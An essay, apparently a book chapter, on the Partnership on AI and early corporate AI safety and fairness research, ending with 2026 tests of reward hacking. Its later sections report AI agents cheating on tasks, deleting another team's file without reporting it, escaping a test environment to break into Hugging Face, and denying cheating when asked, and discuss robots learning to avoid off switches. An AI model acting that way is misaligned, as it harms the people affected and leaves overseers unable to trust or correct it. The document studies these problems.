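The introduction to the tenets later became slightly firmer. An April 2017 copy of the website (Partnership on AI, 2017) said that the Partnership "shares" them. The later version says that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them, which makes clear that the tenets apply to each company. This wording still commits members only to trying, and The Verge (2018) confirmed that joining involved no legally binding promises.

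The Partnership divided its work into six themes:

- safety-critical AI, meaning AI in areas such as health care and transport where errors can kill;
- fair, transparent and accountable AI;
- AI, labour and the economy;
- collaboration between people and AI systems;
- the influence of AI on society, including privacy, democracy and human rights;
- AI for social good.

Most of the Partnership's six themes concern AI ethics. The first covers everyday AI safety, and none mentions the loss of human control over very capable systems, although the word "containment" appears in a long list of subjects for best practice.

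### Who joined and who left

Apple had worked with the founders since before the launch, but it became a member only on 27 January 2017. On the same day the Partnership named six outside directors in a statement reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). They were Kambhampati; Dario Amodei of OpenAI; Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley; Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation; and the economist Jason Furman. With Apple's representative, the board now had 12 members with equal votes. It first met on 3 February.

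Most of the six had no evident stake in the companies' success. Amodei was a doubtful choice for an independent seat because his employer, OpenAI, was a rival AI laboratory that had recently agreed to take discounted computing from Microsoft.

eBay's *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives* lists another 22 organisations that joined in May 2017. Eight were companies, including Intel, Salesforce and Sony. The 14 nonprofits included Human Rights Watch, UNICEF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The partnership now had 17 nonprofits and 14 companies, counting Google and DeepMind as one. An Xconomy article of 16 May, which appears as Centre for Internet and Society's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, raised the question of how much influence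 the nonprofits would have on issues that "could conflict with the business interests" of the companies.

Terah Lyons, a former adviser to the US government's chief technology officer, joined the Partnership on AI as its first executive director in October 2017. On 16 October 2018, the Partnership announced that Baidu had become its first Chinese member. Lyons said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was "incomplete".

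Baidu stayed for less than two years. In June 2020, Knight's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, published in Wired, reported that the company had left, apparently citing the cost of membership and its recent financial difficulties. Wired estimated that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. Baidu had revenue of $15.4 billion in 2019, so the fee cannot have been much of a burden. Worsening relations between the United States and China are a more likely reason, though Baidu said it still shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing renewal. Its departure left the Partnership without a Chinese technology company while China was becoming the main competitor to its American members.

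### From topic to publication

The board approves the Partnership's strategy and every application for membership. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that directors do not decide the content or conclusions of projects. This rule is meant to stop them from dictating the results when a project threatens the founders' profits. The bylaws also require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. If the board decides by simple majority, either group can block a strategy or a new member by voting together, but neither can pass anything alone.

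The Partnership's staff oversee the selection of projects. Partnership on AI's *How We Work* sets out four tests for a new line of work:

1. The partners have the skills, experts and data to make recommendations.
2. The issue needs the Partnership's public voice.
3. The work fits with its other projects.
4. The work could have wide influence, and partners are committed to it, for example by providing money or taking part.

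Small groups of partners and other experts then advise the staff, who write the report, sometimes with text from the partners themselves.

No company therefore had a formal veto over a report, but the first and last tests gave companies considerable informal influence. A study of how well a commercial product works may need data and engineers from the company that sells it, and the company can decline to help. The staff also sought agreement among members, which gave anyone who objected to a recommendation a chance to weaken it.

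Funding gave companies similar influence. Each company makes an annual contribution, while nonprofits do not have to. The Partnership treats the main corporate contributions as general support, so a company cannot use them to commission a particular study, but it can stop contributing if it dislikes the results.

Members otherwise had few duties. They could volunteer for pilot projects, in which an organisation reviews its own practices, picks the systems it wants to improve and reports on what it did. The Partnership's published rules do not require a company to adopt a recommendation, explain why it has not, or let anyone inspect its products. The founders modelled the Partnership on the Global Network Initiative, a body for privacy and free expression, but did not copy its independent assessments of member companies.

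### The report on criminal justice

The Partnership on AI published the charters of its first three working groups on 1 August 2018, nearly two years after the launch. Over 150 people took part, according to its *Working Group Charters*. Each group had two chairs, only one of them from a company. People from the consultancy McKinsey and the Centre for Internet and Society in India chaired the group on labour, and people from Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation chaired the group on safety-critical AI. Verity Harding, who also led DeepMind's ethics unit, chaired the group on fairness with Edward Felten of Princeton.

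The fairness group contributed heavily to the Partnership's first research report, published on 26 April 2019. The report covered the tools that American courts use to help decide whether to hold people in jail before trial. These tools use facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, along with data about other people, to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. California had just passed a law that would have required courts to buy them.

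Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* warns that a tool can be accurate by its makers' measure and still be unsuitable. The makers usually test it on data set aside from the original collection, so the test will not reveal bias in that collection. A tool may also predict arrests well in one place but not in another, or for people awaiting trial but not for people already convicted.

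The report also discusses what a tool should be compared with. No tool will be perfectly fair, and even one that is as fair as the available data allow may be unfair because the data are poor. Many experts compare the tools with the judges they assist, but the Partnership preferred the harder test of comparing them with other possible reforms. For instance, a tool might be less biased than a judge but still do less good than a cheap system for reminding defendants of their court dates.

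An overwhelming majority of the experts consulted agreed that current tools were not ready to help detain anyone without an individual hearing. They thought it might be reasonable to use the tools to release more people automatically. They disagreed about whether a better tool could ever justify detention without a hearing. But Eckersley recalls in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* that the group agreed on what a tool would have to achieve before courts could properly use it. The report lists ten requirements, covering bias, the training of judges and clerks, and outside review. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, said that no available tool met them.

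The report was useful and fairly blunt, and it showed that members with very different views could agree on something specific. The founding companies also had little to lose from it, because they were not the main suppliers of these tools, most of which were much simpler than the companies' own AI. VentureBeat pointed out that facial recognition sales by Microsoft and Amazon had attracted more headlines in the preceding months. Xiang replied that the Partnership had chosen criminal justice because people's liberty was at stake.

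Between 30 and 40 members contributed suggestions or text, but the Partnership said the report did not represent the views of any of them, and Xiang would not name the contributors. This probably made it easier for companies to take part, but it also left readers unable to tell whether Amazon or Google agreed with the report, or whether a company had softened it. Arnold Ventures had helped to introduce risk assessment tools and continued to recommend properly validated ones, but its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) still endorsed the principles.

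### Later guidance

The Partnership's later work moved closer to its members' own products.

| Date | Publication or project |
|---|---|
| 2020 | A guide to facial recognition, with no position on whether anyone should use it |
| November 2020 | A public database of harmful incidents involving AI, which moved to a separate nonprofit in 2022 |
| February 2023 | A framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI creates or alters |
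| June 2023 | Guidelines on sharing the economic gains from AI with workers |
| October 2023 | Guidance on releasing foundation models, the large models on which companies build other AI products |
| 2025 | A report on how developers document the effects of these models after release |

The best evidence of whether organisations used the Partnership's advice comes from its synthetic media framework. Eighteen of the framework's supporters, including Google, submitted case studies of how they had applied it, though the organisations were describing their own conduct.

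The Partnership's work on foundation models also moved much faster than its early projects. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2023* (2024) records that the Partnership set up a working group in July 2023 and launched the guidance that October. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments were asking what rules such models needed.

### Access Now resigns

In October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights group, left the Partnership after about a year. Its main complaints, in a resignation letter it published, were that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership and that Access Now had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitude or persuade them to consult civil society groups systematically.

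Access Now also favoured outright bans on some uses of AI, including facial recognition for mass surveillance, and wanted companies to assess the effect of their products on human rights. The Partnership was unlikely to support such a ban because its members disagreed too much. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported local bans.

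Lyons answered in an interview with VentureBeat (2020) that consensus among so many different organisations took time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said it had taken no position on facial recognition because it decided case by case where it could have the most effect. She added that companies were already making "incremental choices" as a result of their membership, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos made with AI. She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced some companies, but would not name them.

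Lyons's point about time was reasonable, but the evidence of the Partnership's influence was weak. The deepfake contest helped companies with a problem they already wanted to solve, and nobody could check a claim about unnamed companies. Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales of facial recognition to the police in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, but Lyons did not cite this among the Partnership's successes.

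The Partnership had also done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, even though a congressional committee had just accused four of its founders of being monopolies. It had already recommended that governments create special visas for AI researchers, a policy that would help its corporate members hire. This contrast is better evidence for Access Now's complaint than the dispute over facial recognition, because the Partnership could have studied concentrated power without asking its members to agree on a ban.

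### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

All the founding companies still belong to the Partnership. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) shows that it received 53% of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy. It depends less on companies than it did at the start, when the founding companies' grants supported it, but it could hardly continue in its present form without corporate support. It has also appointed Jerremy Holland, a research director from Apple, to chair its board.

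The report's list of partners includes 11 of the 14 nonprofits that joined in May 2017, but only two of the eight companies that joined with them, Intel and Sony. The list is not quite complete, since it omits Salesforce, whose head of ethics praises the Partnership elsewhere in the report. Even so, the nonprofits seem to have stayed longer than the companies, which had to pay. The list includes the ACLU but not Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International or the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

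The Partnership is now much more involved in public policy than its founders said it would be. In 2025 it published a guide to AI laws and standards and took part in work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a role it describes as "shaping" the code. An American government standards agency cited its report on foundation models. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* still says that the Partnership is not a lobbying organisation but hopes to be "a resource to policymakers". Member companies can ignore the Partnership's advice, but it can become binding if a government adopts it.

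Later joint efforts have not been much more binding on companies. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research among developers of the most advanced models. It focuses on severe risks that the Partnership's original themes left out, but it has no nonprofit members and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six governments and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, goes further in its written commitments. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". But according to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta, both members of the Partnership, did not sign it.

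## Safety and fairness research inside the companies

The Partnership on AI sought agreement among its members before recommending anything, but the companies' scientists could publish without consulting competitors. In 2016 and 2017, researchers at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft restated some general worries about AI as technical problems and proposed ways to solve a few of them.

Most of the safety work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Its designers supply a reward function, the rule that calculates the score, and the program learns to maximise the score even if the rule does not capture what they wanted. One method from this period, training from human preferences, later became a standard step in building chatbots. The mismatch between scores and designers' intentions remains a problem, and in tests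 published in December 2026 one Google model cheated in more than 60% of runs.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, three researchers at Google Brain and three from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of open questions about accidents. They defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour caused by a system's poor design, and sorted accidents by cause. Designers may give a system the wrong goal, or they may know the right goal but checking it may take too much effort to do often. A system with the right goal can also do harm while it is learning, or because its training did not prepare it for situations it meets later.

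From these causes they drew five research problems, and they illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | Penalise changes to the surroundings |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Plant a loophole as a trap and stop the robot if it uses it |
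| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone like a sweet wrapper, because nobody can check every decision | Learn cheap signs that predict what a person would say after a careful look |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop | Practise in simulation, or only where someone can undo a mistake |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, having never seen a pet | Recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help |

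The remedies are harder to design than they look. To prevent side effects, for example, designers might penalise the robot for every change to the room since it started, but this would also give it a reason to stop people from moving anything. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops.

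Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory of how precisely the robot can control what happens. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses would count as only one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could even reward the robot for breaking a vase now, since it could then no longer break it later.

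Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It often happens because designers can only reward what they can measure. If they reward a cleaning robot for using bleach because it uses more when it cleans more, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. A robot that earns points for each mess it cleans up can make new messes to clean up. A program with enough access to the machine it runs on could change the stored score directly.

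Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures could not be blamed only on careless designers. The same few causes, such as imperfect sensors and measures that stop working once a system optimises them, produce bad reward functions in many different fields. They therefore wanted general defences, though they found a weakness in nearly all of those they suggested. A limit on the total reward would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. A trap would reveal cheating by a simple program, but a sufficiently capable one might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

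### Why researchers took the list seriously

*Concrete Problems* helped make safety a respectable subject by describing it in terms machine-learning researchers already used. Much of the earlier public discussion had followed Bostrom and concerned superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without "these extreme scenarios", which could lead to imprecise speculation. They pointed to systems that companies were building or might build soon, such as robot helicopters, speech recognisers and software that controls industrial machinery.

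"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments that a graduate student could run on each problem it described, such as putting a simulated robot among vases and testing whether it learned to avoid them without instructions. Two of the problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, already had large technical literatures, so some people who didn't consider themselves safety researchers learned that their work of many years counted as safety research.

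Influential people in the field supported the list. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gave detailed comments. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, worked on it with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls it a "landmark paper" and still uses its five problems to describe the field.

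"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still took long-term risks seriously. It warned that a system whose reward depends on a person might have an incentive to "coerce or harm" that person, which is close to what Bostrom feared. It presented research on practical problems as likely to be useful against both near and distant risks. That depends on whether defences that work on weak systems also work on strong ones. The paper's own example of the trap gives reason for doubt, because the trap works only as long as the system fails to recognise it.

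DeepMind turned several of the problems into tests in late 2017 with AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple games in which a program moves around a small grid. In one game, the program can reach its destination in a way that changes the grid irreversibly. In some of the games, the program has access only to the reward function, while the researchers judge it by a second score that includes safety. A program can therefore earn a high reward and still fail the test. Fortune described the work more dramatically, under the headline "Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break Free and ..." (Meyer, 2017).

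### How to interrupt a robot without teaching it to resist

Reporters had written about DeepMind's safety research in the same way a year earlier, after Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied what happens when people repeatedly stop a machine that is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* assumes that the designers chose the right reward function and addresses the concern that the interruptions themselves might change what the machine learns.

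"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. Carrying is more important, so the robot should learn to go out. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip outside falls to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. By the same reasoning, a robot that could disable its off switch might learn that doing so increased its reward.

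Orseau and Armstrong changed how an interruption works, so that the operator's button temporarily forces the robot to follow different instructions, such as "stop moving". The robot then seems to have chosen to stop, so the interruption does not look like part of the task. They called a system safely interruptible if, over time, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong compared two well-known methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action, both move the estimate a little towards this target:

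*r* + *γQ*(next situation, next action)

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning calculates the target from the best next action the robot could take, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if the operator forced it.

Once the warehouse robot is outside, its best action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. If we ignore *γ* and later rewards, Q-learning values going outside at 1 whether or not the operator then shuts the robot down. Sarsa uses 1 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones, for an average of 0.5. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going outside, while the Sarsa robot stays in and sorts. Orseau and Armstrong modified Sarsa to use the action the robot would have chosen for itself, and proved that the modified version is safely interruptible.

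Their proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes while the robot is learning, because a robot that the operator always stops in a certain situation never learns what would have happened there. The designers can gradually raise the button's reliability towards 100%. The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, so they don't cover accidents that cause permanent damage.

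Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an ideal learner in a much wider range of worlds. They offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent machine must resist being switched off. But no computer could run that ideal learner, and they did not know whether every practical method could be made safe. They were unsure, for example, about policy search, which adjusts a program's behaviour directly instead of relying on estimates like *Q*. OpenAI and DeepMind used methods of this type the following year to train programs from human preferences.

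### The "big red button"

The phrase "big red button" appeared in the paper's own summary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) in Berkeley, with which Armstrong was also associated, announced the work on 1 June as research on "error-tolerant agent designs". Press coverage focused on the button. TechRadar's *Don't panic* reported that Google was working on a "kill switch" that would let people turn off superintelligent systems. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described an attempt to stop robots "dominating humanity", and Newsweek wrote of an "out-of-control rogue agent". The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) began with films about robots taking over.

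Orseau and Armstrong assumed that a button existed, though Google had not built one, and asked how to keep a learning system from developing a reason to avoid it. The reporters were right that the two researchers had superintelligence in mind, since they cited Bostrom and addressed his argument. But readers could easily have concluded that Google had nearly solved the problem of controlling such a machine, when it had a theorem about a few learning methods.

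Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was among the first to write about the danger of losing control of AI. In *Interruptibility* (2017), he described Orseau and Armstrong's work as groundbreaking but placed it within the larger problem of corrigibility, designing an advanced AI system that lets its makers correct their mistakes. A system might avoid learning from past interruptions and still work out from general knowledge of the world that people can switch it off. Orseau and Armstrong also left planned interruptions for later work. A robot that its owners switch off every night at 2 a.m. ought to know this, so that it does not start a delicate job at 1:59.

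### Learning what people prefer

In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training a program when nobody can write down a good reward function. They collaborated even though OpenAI's founders had set up their laboratory partly to compete with DeepMind. The first two authors listed were Christiano, who had moved to OpenAI, and Jan Leike of DeepMind. Amodei and Legg were also authors.

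In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Most people can recognise well-scrambled eggs, but they are hard to define in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A person could show the robot what to do, but this does not work if the robot's body is very different from a human's. A person could also score everything the robot does, but reinforcement learning programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for anyone to watch.

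Their answer was to train a second neural network, the reward predictor, to imitate a person's judgement. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The program practises its task, and a standard learning method adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the predictor assigns.
2. The computer shows a person two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person chooses the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared.
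3. The computer adjusts the predictor so that it agrees better with the person's choices so far.

The program gets its scores from the predictor and needs a person only occasionally. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring one.

To learn from a choice, the predictor must turn its rewards into a probability. It adds up the rewards it would give to each moment of a clip. If the totals for the two clips are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

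*P* = e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂))

Suppose the predictor gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so *P* is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. With a difference of 3, the probability rises to 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one will win.

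If the person picks the first clip, the predictor was roughly right and changes little. If the person picks the second, which it had given a 27% chance, the predictor changes more, raising the reward for what happened in the second clip and lowering it for the first. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This reduces the predictor's 73% to 71% and caps its predictions at 95%, so a single careless answer cannot distort it too much.

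### The backflip and the endless rally

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, and it is not obvious how anyone would. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback for both robots themselves, so these results are weaker evidence that the method works with ordinary users.

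Contractors who knew nothing about the method supplied most of the human feedback in the other tests. They received one or two sentences about each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match programs that had learned from the real reward function. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program beat a conventional learner at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. It failed to pass the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

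The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did. For a typical Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and that five hours of human labour at the American minimum wage cost about $36. There was little point in reducing the number of comparisons much further, because the computing already cost nearly as much as the labour.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to play Pong, a simple tennis game, without losing points but also without scoring any, so the same rally repeated indefinitely. The predictor had learned from early, clumsy play that missing the ball was bad, but those examples included too little good play for it to learn that scoring was the aim.

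This was a new kind of reward hacking, in which the program exploited a gap in what the predictor had learned about people's wishes, rather than rules that people had written. Amodei and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a system might find errors in a learned reward function, and that freezing the function before training began would prevent anyone from correcting it later. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the program improves. Such feedback helps only when people can tell good behaviour from bad.

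### Equal opportunity for borrowers

The companies' researchers also worked on AI ethics, where the most influential technical question was how to tell whether a system discriminates. In October 2016, Moritz Hardt of Google and two university researchers gave an answer in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The paper considered systems that predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan, and compared how they treat two groups.

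They rejected two simpler rules. The first was to remove race or sex from the lender's data, but other details, such as an address, often reveal them. The second, known as demographic parity, was to approve the same share of applicants from each group. A lender could satisfy that rule by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The rule would also forbid a perfect prediction if more people in one group would repay.

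Under equality of opportunity, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to:

Pr(approved | group A, would repay) = Pr(approved | group B, would repay)

The table shows an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from each group. At first it approves everyone whose credit score is above a single cut-off. Then it uses a higher cut-off for group A and a lower one for group B.

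| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| **Single cut-off:** repayers approved | 720 (90%) | 300 (60%) |
| **Single cut-off:** defaulters approved | 60 (30%) | 75 (15%) |
| **Separate cut-offs:** repayers approved | 640 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| **Separate cut-offs:** defaulters approved | 40 (20%) | 150 (30%) |

With a single cut-off, reliable borrowers in group B have a much lower chance of a loan than those in group A. Separate cut-offs give reliable borrowers in both groups an 80% chance, which satisfies the definition. They do not satisfy demographic parity, because the lender approves 68% of all applicants from group A and 55% from group B. They also fail a stricter test that Hardt and colleagues called equalized odds, which also requires defaulters to have the same chance of approval in both groups.

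The new rule costs the lender money. The lender approves 20 more people who will repay but also 55 more who will not, and it turns away 80 reliable borrowers in group A whom it would have accepted before. Hardt and colleagues saw this cost as an advantage. Group B suffered under the single cut-off because the credit score was a poor guide to which of its members would repay. With the new rule, the lender loses money until it finds a better guide, so it has a reason to look for one.

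Companies could adopt the method easily because it only adjusts a finished system's decisions, without retraining the system. But a lender using it has to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently, which may be illegal where the law forbids lenders to consider race. The lender must also know which applicants would have repaid, and it rarely learns this about people it turned down.

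Hardt and colleagues themselves identified a deeper limit of tests that use only predictions, outcomes and group membership. They imagined one score that uses a person's group directly, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, and another that uses only income, which predicts repayment but differs between the groups. Most people would call the first score profiling and find the second more acceptable, but the researchers constructed a case in which both produce exactly the same statistics. No such test can distinguish them, so someone has to examine how the score works and decide what is fair.

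Microsoft and Google also set up research groups for this kind of work. Microsoft's FATE group (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) brought together computer scientists and social scientists at the company's New York laboratory. Its members helped propose "datasheets" that would tell users who had gathered a dataset, how, and what it was suitable for. Google's PAIR programme (People + AI Research) studied how people understand and use AI. It released Facets, a free program that displays a dataset so that engineers can spot gaps, such as a group of people who hardly appear in it. These tools made problems easier to find, but product teams still had to decide whether to use them and what to do about the results.

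### How small the work was

The companies did not publish separate figures for safety research, so any estimate is rough. *Concrete Problems*, *Safely Interruptible Agents* and the work on human preferences had 12 different authors between them. If all 12 had worked on nothing else, at a generous £500,000 a year each, they would have cost £6 million a year, or 3% of the £200 million that DeepMind alone spent on staff in 2017.

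Actual spending on safety was higher than this figure, because other people worked on it too. But even five times the figure would have been only 15% of DeepMind's wage bill, and several of the 12 people counted worked at Google Brain and OpenAI. The rest of the money went mostly to making AI more capable. Spending on fairness research was also small compared with the billions of dollars that the technology giants spent on AI deals each year.

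A few people with modest computers produced ideas that the field still uses, so safety research did not need a huge budget to be valuable. This reflects well on the companies, but they can also be criticized for not funding more of it, since they could easily have afforded ten times as much.

### From backflips to chatbots

Training from human preferences lasted because it solved a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an early improvement by a team led by Borja Ibarz, which trained a program to imitate human demonstrations and then refined its behaviour with comparisons. OpenAI used the same sequence to train language models for InstructGPT, introduced in January 2022, and ChatGPT, introduced that November.

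A language model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions. To make it helpful, developers first train it on good answers that people wrote. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward predictor learns from their choices. In the formula, the score for a whole answer replaces the total reward for a clip. Other developers, including Google and Anthropic, adopted versions of the method. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls the formula a widely used model of human choices in this kind of research.

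It is hard to say how much safer preference training has made AI. It helps developers teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, which sped up the race that worried many safety researchers. And because the predictor learns what people approve of, a chatbot can raise its score by flattering them or sounding sure of a wrong answer.

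The fairness work also remained in use, though on a smaller scale. Fairlearn, a free toolkit that began at Microsoft, includes a version of Hardt and colleagues' method for choosing separate cut-offs for different groups. Safe interruptibility had less practical effect. It did not obviously improve any product, and it applied most clearly to learning methods that chatbot developers seldom use.

### Reward hacking in 2026

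Ten years after *Concrete Problems*, reward hacking is an everyday problem for companies that train AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

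In one scenario, the tester asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called this a side effect, because the agent did its job but ignored the damage, like the robot that knocked over the vase.

The models differed greatly. The table gives some results from Gray Swan and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

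| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two names on *Concrete Problems*, later helped found Anthropic. But Google employed them when they wrote it, and DeepMind helped invent preference training, so early research on a problem did not guarantee a good result later. The gap between Google's models suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating when they try, though Gemini 3.8 Flash is also older than the two Gemini 4 models.

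A low rate is only partly reassuring. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA also reports that Anthropic researchers found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a similar concern about Gray Swan's results.

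The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks that summer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated, though AISI had not told them to, and that most did not admit it when asked. People could see for themselves whether Hopper had landed its backflip, but they now need AI to help them check whether an agent has done its work honestly. AISI used another AI model to search records of the models' reasoning and actions for rule-breaking. It treats its counts as minimums because this monitor may have missed some cases.

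## Published principles, signed letters and advice to governments

Between June 2016 and October 2017, Microsoft's chief executive, IBM, Intel and the industry's lobby group in Washington each published a list of principles for building AI. Senior people at DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Apple signed letters and lists of principles that others had written. Most of these texts named similar values, such as transparency and fairness, but did not assign anyone to check whether companies followed them. Microsoft and Google each made a more substantial commitment. Microsoft set up a committee whose reviews led the company to turn down some customers. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025.

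### Tay and Nadella's six rules

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users soon worked out how to make it post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Chief executive Satya Nadella later blamed a "concerted attack" by people trying to pollute the data Tay learned from, according to Quartz's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on artificial intelligence, algorithmic accountability*. He said AI had to withstand such attacks, just as ordinary software has to withstand floods of hostile traffic. He also wondered whether Microsoft should test a chatbot on a different set of conversations before releasing it.

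Three months after Tay, on 28 June, Nadella published an essay in Slate about what AI "must" do. Boyle (2016), in *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, counted six rules for the technology and four for people living with it. MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* quotes the six for the technology, which say that AI must:

- assist humanity and respect human autonomy;
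- be transparent, so that people understand how it works;
- make work more efficient without destroying people's dignity;
- protect personal and group information in ways that earn trust;
- be accountable, so that people can undo unintended harm;
- guard against bias.

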